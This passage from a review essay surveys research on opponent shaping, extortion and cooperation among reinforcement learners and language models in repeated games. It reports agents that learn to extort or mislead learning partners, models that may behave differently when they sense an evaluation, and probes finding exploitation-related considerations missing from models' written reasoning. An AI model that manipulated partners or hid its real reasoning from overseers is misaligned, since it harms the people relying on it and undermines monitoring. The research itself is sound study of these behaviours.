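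Meulemans and colleagues found that shaping agents learned to extort naive learners even if they started out always defecting. When two of these agents then trained against each other, they came to cooperate. The example above suggests that this happens because extortion gives a second extortioner the same incentive to cooperate as it gives a naive learner. Each agent's partner returns cooperation 60 per cent of the time, so an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gets back about 1.2.

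Shaping agents that trained only with each other from the start remained stuck in mutual defection, since none of them could watch a partner learn in response to its moves. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation. They had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they had.

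The same account explains when LOLA fails. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked ahead only a few of their partner's learning steps. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against one of these policies, which extorted it into cooperating on unequal terms. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume that they can shape a naive partner without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

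### Learning about a partner during one game

An agent may be open to shaping even without separate training episodes, because a network that processes the whole history of a game can change its behaviour during the game while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the naive learners with agents that infer in context how their co-player behaves. These agents played games of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Each agent learned from its own rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, without access to the other's parameters. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms.

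Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection if the researchers left out the random programs or told each agent at the start who its partner was. An agent that was told could use one policy for programs and another for learners, so it no longer needed to identify its partner from the partner's moves and adapt to it.

Weis and colleagues tested the steps of their explanation separately:

1. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to find the best reply to each one during a game.
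2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other and became more cooperative, both during games and from one game to the next.

This is stronger evidence than a high cooperation rate alone, because removing the supposed cause removed the cooperation. It also shows how much the outcome depends on other partners. The payoffs between the two learners were the same in every version, and the versions differed only in whom else the learners played and what they knew about their partners.

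### A rule that rewards reciprocity

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a short formula. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average prospects in that situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

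A₁(t) + βγ · [sum over earlier k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, the formula favours actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, actions that hurt the partner.

For example, suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and only one round has been played. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +1, the total is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was −1, the total is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so cooperation becomes less likely.

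Duque and colleagues derived the rule by assuming that the partner chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to the partner. They also proved that LOLA has a similar structure. In games of 16 rounds, their agents learned something close to Tit-for-Tat. This is less surprising than it was for LOLA, because the formula itself comes close to specifying that the agent should return good for good and bad for bad. During training, the method needs estimates of the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards, but it doesn't need the partner's parameters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how the rule extends to larger groups, with a term added for each of the other agents.

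### When cooperation is not a single move

In a sequential social dilemma, agents move around a simulated world, and cooperating takes many actions instead of a single "cooperate" move. The researcher therefore has to decide which behaviour counts as cooperation.

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Foerster and colleagues measured cooperation by the share of coins that matched the collector's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when they had to estimate the other agent's policy.

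These shares understate the difference. Together, the two agents gain an average of 0 points per coin at 50 per cent, 0.2 at 60 per cent and 0.6 at 80 per cent. An agent that moves badly and rarely reaches a coin also does its partner little harm, so researchers need to look at the points earned as well as the share.

Meulemans and colleagues used a two-player game called CleanUp-lite, in which apples grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river. An agent can leave the cleaning to its partner, and can also "zap" its partner to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples to share. When shaping agents played each other after training in a mixed group, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

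In the largest test by Duque and colleagues, seven agents harvested apples that do not grow back once a patch is bare. Five were copies of the trained agent and two were exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained as an exploiter scores 1, agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. Following the rules of an earlier contest, the researchers tested the best of ten trained agents, so a typical agent might do worse.

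### Shaping language models

Reinforcement learning can remove a language model's initial tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B to disguise the game. All drifted towards defection. The researchers then trained the fairly small Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment. It averaged 2.96 points a round against itself, compared with 1.0 when they removed the shaping term.

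They also designed a game that includes conversation. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. The table shows average rewards for the player on the left:

| | Against its own kind | Against a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|
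| Trained on its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Training on the sum of the rewards produces the most cooperation but leaves the model open to exploitation because it never learns to retaliate. The Advantage Alignment models achieved less of the joint gain but lost little to selfish partners. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, whose answers became malformed.

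The Advantage Alignment models also cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that always cooperates, although a far-sighted, selfish agent would exploit such a partner. The models had probably learned reciprocity as a general habit, instead of predicting what each partner would do.

Shaping can also make language models much less cooperative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small model, without giving either access to the other's parameters. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round episode, and the other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes. Two ordinary learners always defected and earned 1 point each per round, but the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10.

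The partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. In the earlier example of extortion, cooperating was the victim's best reply, but here the shaper had led its partner into a mistake. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply. It then held its cooperation rate steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, giving up immediate gains for larger later ones, as a patient agent should. Finally, it reduced its cooperation further, to a very low rate.

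Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, but left the partner's payoffs the same. Every run ended in mutual cooperation. The ability to influence a learner can therefore serve either purpose, depending on what the shaper's designer rewards. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because the shaper cooperated while its partner defected.

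### When shapers meet strangers

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DUOS, a method for training an agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, a trained network uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to determine how the agent's policy changes. The network has no access to the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. After 50 matches, naive learners cooperated with DUOS in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. When DUOS played a copy of itself, mutual cooperation reached 99.8 per cent by the end.

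The contrast is impressive, since DUOS has to distinguish these partners by their moves. But when DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their payoffs. With their payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), one agent's switch to cooperation always raises that average, either from 1 to 2.5 or from 2.5 to 3. This removes the dilemma, as Banfield's shared reward did. Because the training rewarded cooperation between copies, their high cooperation provides little evidence that self-interested shapers would learn to cooperate on their own.

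Lee and colleagues also held a tournament between shaping methods. Shapers from different methods mostly did badly together. M-FOS and the related method SHAPER averaged 1.42 and 1.35 points a round against each other, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3. DUOS and LOLA did better together, averaging 2.58 and 2.76. The tournament ranked methods by points rather than wins, so DUOS came first overall even though it scored less than its partner in six of its eight pairings.

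The low scores fit the view that agents trained only against naive learners learn to extort, but they don't show that every method fails with unfamiliar agents. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the mixed-group training of COALA-PG, which has no released code, so they entered a version trained only against naive learners. They left out Advantage Alignment because all six of their attempts to reproduce its Prisoner's Dilemma result failed. Until other researchers reproduce both, it is hard to know how reliably either method produces cooperation.

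### Whether a shaping agent is committed

A shaping agent often gains by holding to a policy while its partner adapts, like a leader who moves first and leaves the other player to choose the best response. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, the shaper's weights could not change for five episodes, while its partner learned after each one. The shaper's policy was therefore irrevocable during those episodes, and irrevocability is part of what game theorists mean by commitment.

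In the clearest example, Piche and colleagues froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new, selfish learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate because that was its best reply to a partner that answered defection with defection. When they instead froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the learner found ways to exploit it, such as claiming that scissors beat rock. A fixed policy promotes cooperation only if cooperating is the other agent's best reply to it.

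This kind of leadership works without an announcement, unlike the buyer's bet in Schelling's example. A learner discovers from its own rewards which moves are better, so it doesn't need to know that its partner's policy is fixed. But it needs enough time to learn, and until then the leader has to accept the lower rewards that come from punishing defections.

A leader can also change its policy while influencing other learners. When Lee and colleagues replayed their games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, naive learners cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, down from 92.9 per cent. DUOS had influenced them by changing its policy as they learned. However, the final policy came from a stage when DUOS was exploiting partners that already cooperated, so a different fixed policy might have worked better. If DUOS is committed to anything, it is to a fixed way of learning.

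The designers decided how often each of these agents would learn, just as Banfield set ψ. No agent gave up any payoff to learn more slowly, and none could have refused to. The schedule therefore affects the partner as a commitment would, but the agent did not precommit.

The advantage also depends on the other agent adapting faster. If both learn equally slowly, each waits for the other to respond, and neither leads. This happened in Meulemans and colleagues' groups made up only of shaping agents, which defected.

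## Language models in repeated games

Most researchers study how a language model plays repeated games without changing its weights, but Piche et al. and Garcia Segura et al. used the games to train models. After each round, a program calculates the points, adds the round to the history in the prompt and sends the prompt to the model to get its next move. The model's partner may be a fixed program such as Tit-for-Tat, another model or a person.

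The model's only record of earlier rounds is what the next prompt contains. Experimenters can therefore lengthen or shorten that record, or give the model an invented history and ask what it would do next.

### Early experiments

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten-round games against each other, simple programs and people. The models, now several generations old, did well in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and other games that reward self-interest, but less well in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving. After a single defection by its partner, it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating (described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

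This constant defection looks like a grudge, but it is also the best reply to a partner that will cooperate whatever happens. The study's preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), acknowledges this ambiguity.

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, also old models, in games of 100 rounds against a partner that defected at random, at a rate the researchers varied. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, and rarely retaliated if the partner defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. A random partner doesn't react to what the model does, so the forgiving models gave up points without gaining any later reward, although they could not have known this at the start.

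### One round and many

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen3 model and the older GPT-4o. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round versions of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

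The models cooperated much more when they kept the same partner and each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Their average earnings rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models, the payoffs in each round and the goal stayed the same, so repetition must account for the difference. Most of the reasons the models wrote down concerned their own points, as one would expect of selfish players who care about later rounds.

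Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever model earned the most. In the single-round games, this drove out GPT-4o, and average earnings fell to 0.02. In the repeated games, the same switching raised average earnings to 0.99.

A model can also cooperate with a copy of itself because it infers that their choices are correlated. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that cooperation with a copy depended on this inference. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. A player who expects its partner to make the same move is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P), so it may cooperate in a single round without expecting any benefit in later rounds.

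### A known last round

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play ten-round games with one another and with copies of themselves. When told in the prompt that a game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of every game and in none of the earlier rounds.

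The other four models therefore gave up points by cooperating in the last round. Defection would have earned them more whatever their partner did, so trust in the partner cannot explain why they cooperated.

Several models from late 2025 and early 2026 do play differently in the last round. In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the games that tested cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and over 54 per cent of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also always defected in the last round. Against Tit-for-Tat, the best possible plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this earns 32 points over ten rounds, compared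 with 30 for cooperating throughout.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and in 57 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction.

Opus 4.6's 57 per cent cooperation rate in the last round also depends on what its partners did. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. The same pattern would produce a 57 per cent rate in the last round if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in the ninth. Its cooperation may therefore have declined because some partners defected, rather than because the game was about to end.

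Tewolde and colleagues instructed a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise its own points in single-round games, and it nearly always defected. If the model does value cooperation in itself, that instruction was enough to override the value.

Last-round behaviour is informative only if the model knows which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation of 89 to 95 per cent through round 15 of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An earlier version of the paper described the game's maximum length as known, but the prompt did not include it. The models' continued cooperation was therefore not evidence that they had failed to reason backwards from the end.

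### The chance of another round

Pal and colleagues also asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. This let them study its strategy directly, without having it play whole games. They then varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1 to 50 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less likely to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma did not depend on whether the continuation probability was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

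This insensitivity does not show that the models ignored the future. Given the payoffs in both studies, cooperation could be sustained at continuation probabilities of 0.5 or higher, and neither study tested a lower one. A player who answers any defection with permanent defection has no reason to change strategy within that range. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at every probability Pal and colleagues tested.

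Claude's strategy did not deter constant defection. Claude cooperated in every situation except after being exploited, when it defected once. A partner that always defects alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, because Claude cooperates again after each mutual defection. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so constant defection is more profitable if there is any chance that the game will end after each round. If that chance is one half, constant defection earns an expected 7.3 points and constant cooperation earns 6.

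Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, raised the chance of the game ending to 75 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, each prompt included this probability, the payoffs and the full history. Google's Gemini models became less forgiving when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and defected unconditionally at 75 per cent.

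OpenAI's models responded in the opposite way to Gemini when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10 to 25 per cent. After successfully exploiting a partner, they returned to cooperation 56 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent, although they had fewer rounds in which to benefit from it. Gemini's response is better evidence that a model takes later rounds into account than a high cooperation rate would be.

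### The same partner or a new one

People cooperate much less when their partner changes after every round. Tewolde and colleagues found the same with language models, even though each model could see its new partner's recent moves. Models that changed partners earned an average of 0.32 on the study's scale, compared with 0.59 for models that kept the same partner. When models could also see the moves of their partner's earlier partners, average earnings fell to 0.23.

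In theory, records of players' past behavior can sustain cooperation, because a player's next partner may respond to a defection by defecting too. But the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They seem to have had trouble using reputations, rather than simply failing to account for the future benefit of cooperation.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played the same game for 100 rounds. To disguise the game, they called the two moves blue and yellow. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Most of the models hardly responded to the change or cooperated more:

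| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Gao and Raffo conclude that these models are not yet reliable substitutes for human participants. The experiment is less informative about how the models respond to a change of partner, because when it changed the partner, it also removed the models' record of the partner's moves and paired them with an agent that had no memory. The prompt for the fixed-partner games also told the model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

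A preference for the letter B or for the first option could also explain Qwen's perfect cooperation. The models answered with a single letter, and B, for blue, always meant cooperation and came first in the prompt. Swapping the colours in half of the games would have tested this.

Other researchers are more optimistic that language models can imitate people. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* that models can reproduce human cooperation in game experiments. Singh (2025) found in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that when a partner switched strategy, models adapted within a few rounds, as fast as people or faster.

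### Longer histories

A model needs some history to reciprocate, but more history does not always help. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80.

The models tended to defect when they could see no previous rounds. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see up to five, and it fell as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperating.

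Liu and colleagues tested whether prompt length caused the drop in cooperation by replacing the real history with invented rounds of cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length. This restored much of the lost cooperation, so the models were reacting to what the history contained. A short memory makes it easier to forgive, because an isolated defection soon drops out of a two-round history but stays in an 80-round history long after the partner has gone back to cooperating.

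The effect of memory may depend on how much the experimenter adds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues found no difference between showing two, three or four past rounds. Liu and colleagues' prompts also told the models to aim for the highest total reward over the long term, so some of the cooperation may have come from that instruction.

### Differences between developers and generations

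The 25 models in Affonso's study coordinated and competed in similar ways, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash.

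These small models all played one another as well as fixed programs, so their cooperation rates are reasonably comparable. The nine largest models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only fixed programs, with one game per pairing. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent, but part of this gap could come from the difference in partners.

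The models' responses to their partner's last move are more revealing than their averages. The table gives the percentage of the time that each model cooperated:

| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |

Opus 4.6 played much like Tit-for-Tat. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated after a defection, but Tit-for-Tat never does either. Identifying a grudge requires checking whether a model still refuses to cooperate once its partner has started cooperating again.

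Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, which makes little sense as a strategy. But the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' experiment, and Liu and colleagues found it consistently cooperative. The studies differed in their prompts, partners and the randomness of the model's answers, and Affonso's figures combine several games. One or more of these differences must matter a great deal, so a cooperation rate describes a model in a particular experiment rather than the model in general.

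Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked models for complete strategies instead of single moves, extending earlier work by Willis and colleagues on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The models then turned the strategies into programs, which played games of 1,000 rounds.

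Zúñiga Bolívar used the results to simulate a population of 12 agents. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies, and the simulation ran until all agents had the same attitude. When the population began with four agents with each attitude, the agents most often all ended up cooperative in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral in the other two.

Zúñiga Bolívar interprets this as a cooperative bias in the models, but much of it follows from the payoffs. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round against each other, while its aggressive ones earned about 1 against anyone. The model also wrote cooperative strategies because the prompt asked for them. The neutral strategies are better evidence of a model's own tendencies. With the same prompt, every model's neutral strategies cooperated with each other at least 88 per cent of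 the time.

But when eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive and random errors reversed one move in ten, the aggressive attitude won between 52 and 77 per cent of the time, often close to its starting share of two thirds.

Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their developers' newest models. Their results do not reliably predict how their successors play, because cooperation has risen from one model generation to the next at one company and fallen at another.

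### Reasoning and cooperation

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared such models with similar ones that answer directly. The table gives the number of times out of 100 that each cooperated in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
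| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning made a large difference for models from two of the four developers. Defection is a selfish player's best move in a single round, so reasoning may have helped the models analyze the game correctly. The results do not show that it made them less patient.

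Li and Shirado also had groups of four play a public goods game for ten rounds. The game doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the group, so a player who contributed a point got half a point back. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

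Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that they would play repeatedly, because the models might have learned in training that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. They told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain". So although o1's play looks like a failure to invest in future cooperation, it is hard to know how it would have played if it had been told that nine more rounds would follow.

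In another test, GPT-4o broke the single-round public goods problem into steps before deciding. Its cooperation fell from 96 per cent with no intermediate steps to 33 per cent with 15. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Such a step favours defection, so the drop may reflect the content of the reasoning as well as its length.

The gap between models with and without reasoning has mostly closed in newer models. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and that Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates differed by half a percentage point. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.65 without reasoning and 0.63 with it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including the ones that answer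 directly.

Reasoning can also support cooperation if it concerns the future. Liu and colleagues found that models that still cooperated when shown a long history used more words about long-term benefits. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of such reasoning from a public goods game. When the model was shown 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, three of which were not in the training examples.

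This is stronger evidence than the word counts, because Liu and colleagues changed the reasoning and observed the effect. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate regardless of its reasons. In their other experiments, removing the written reasoning often made cooperation decline less as the history grew.

### Recognising the game

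Researchers usually avoid naming the Prisoner's Dilemma, and many replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, to keep models from repeating what they have read about the game. Pal and colleagues used L and R. Affonso chose at random from six pairs of letters and also varied the order of the options, so that a preference for one letter or position wouldn't be mistaken for cooperation.

Even with neutral labels, a model could recognize the game from its payoffs, since 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the most familiar ones. Pal and colleagues therefore also tested payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 10 + x for exploiting a partner and x for mutual defection, which make the threshold for sustaining cooperation x/10. Most of the models cooperated less as x rose, as they should, although not always steadily. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy until x reached 10, when mutual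 cooperation no longer gave a higher payoff than mutual defection. The other models must have used the numbers, but Claude could have been following a fixed rule.

Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game more thoroughly by presenting it as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the aggressive attitude then won 24 per cent of the balanced simulations, up from 2 per cent with the plain prompt. The cooperative strategies cooperated less well with each other, earning 2.57 points a round instead of 3. The model may not have applied its knowledge of the game to the disguised version, or it may have made errors when translating its strategy from the story into the game.

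Fontana and colleagues used extra prompts to check whether their models understood the game, according to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). Such checks can rule out simple confusion about the payoffs, but a model that passes may still not understand how its move will affect later rounds.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the structure of the game. Pal and colleagues' original prompt already explained that the reward was the total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost all the time. The added sentence did not change what the models could earn, so they probably took it as a hint about how to behave. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. Leon and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models cooperated more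 when prompted in English than in Arabic or Mandarin.

A model may also treat the prompt as a test and choose a move to make a good impression. A prompt that contains only payoffs and a choice between two letters looks very much like an experiment, and neutral labels don't change that. Affonso planned versions with cover stories but did not run them at scale. A direct test would place the same choice inside an ordinary task and compare the model's moves with and without a mention of evaluation in the prompt.

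### What written reasoning reveals

Models' explanations often match their moves. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until the ninth round, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in the tenth. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected about 32,000 written explanations in their tournaments. Such explanations could describe how the model reached its decision, or they could be plausible stories that had little effect on it.

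In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed programs. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that chance is high enough to make cooperation with Tit-for-Tat worthwhile.

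They divided the model's reasoning into sentences. After each one, they interrupted it and measured how likely it was to cooperate and which kind of partner it thought it had. From their figures, one can work out the average probability of cooperating before and after reasoning:

| Partner | Best move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 73% | 17% |
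| Always defects | Defect | 66% | 6% |
| Random | Defect | 68% | 13% |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against the first three partners and worsened it against Tit-for-Tat. Tirapongprasert and colleagues emphasise that the model played better when it identified its partner correctly. But reasoning also made it more likely to defect against every partner in the table, which happened to be right for three of them. The model still distinguished between partners to some extent, cooperating more with Tit-for-Tat than with the others.

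In 94.6 per cent of the Tit-for-Tat rounds that the model ended by misidentifying its partner's strategy, it had considered the correct one earlier in its reasoning. Once both players had defected for several rounds, it tended to conclude that its partner always defects. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the partner plays Tit-for-Tat or always defects, so the model could distinguish the two only by cooperating and observing the response.

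The model's written reasoning affected what followed. In one round, the model noted that its partner had cooperated almost every time. Removing that sentence changed the model's later predictions, including those about its partner. Across the games, changes in the model's belief about its partner tended to come before changes in its intended move. These results are better evidence of why the model chose a move than an explanation it gives afterward.

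The written reasoning was still incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model is disposed to produce from its internal activity. In 73.9 per cent of rounds, the lens detected words related to exploitation that never appeared in the reasoning. For words related to punishment, the figure was 70.6 per cent. Punishment words were more common when the partner played Tit-for-Tat than when it always cooperated or always defected, so they partly tracked whether the partner could retaliate.

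These words may be clues to considerations the model did not write down. But the lens lists 20 candidate words at each position in a long text, so some relevant words will probably appear even if they have no influence on the move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest removing the patterns for these words from the model's activity at the point where its belief settles, to see whether it would reconsider.

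## Tests that offer agents a way to bind themselves

Some researchers have given artificial agents an extra move that binds or announces their later play. The researchers can then see whether agents use the move, how agents play with and without it, and whether agents do what they announced.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement learners agree to pay one another for certain moves. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the environment makes the payments automatically. Their example uses Banfield's payoffs with 2 subtracted from each, and a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. With Banfield's numbers, the game under contract looks like this:

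| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns a player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect, as would a fine of that size for defecting. Each player can expect 1 point with the contract and 0 without it, so selfish players should sign.

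Payments can also produce cooperation that a commitment to act could not produce alone. In Cleanup, a river-cleaning game like CleanUp-lite, no selfish agent would bind itself to clean for free, but an agent that eats the apples can pay another to clean. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if a single agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium with credible threats maximises the agents' total reward. The proposer can keep the whole gain, since the others have no reason to refuse a contract that leaves them no worse off.

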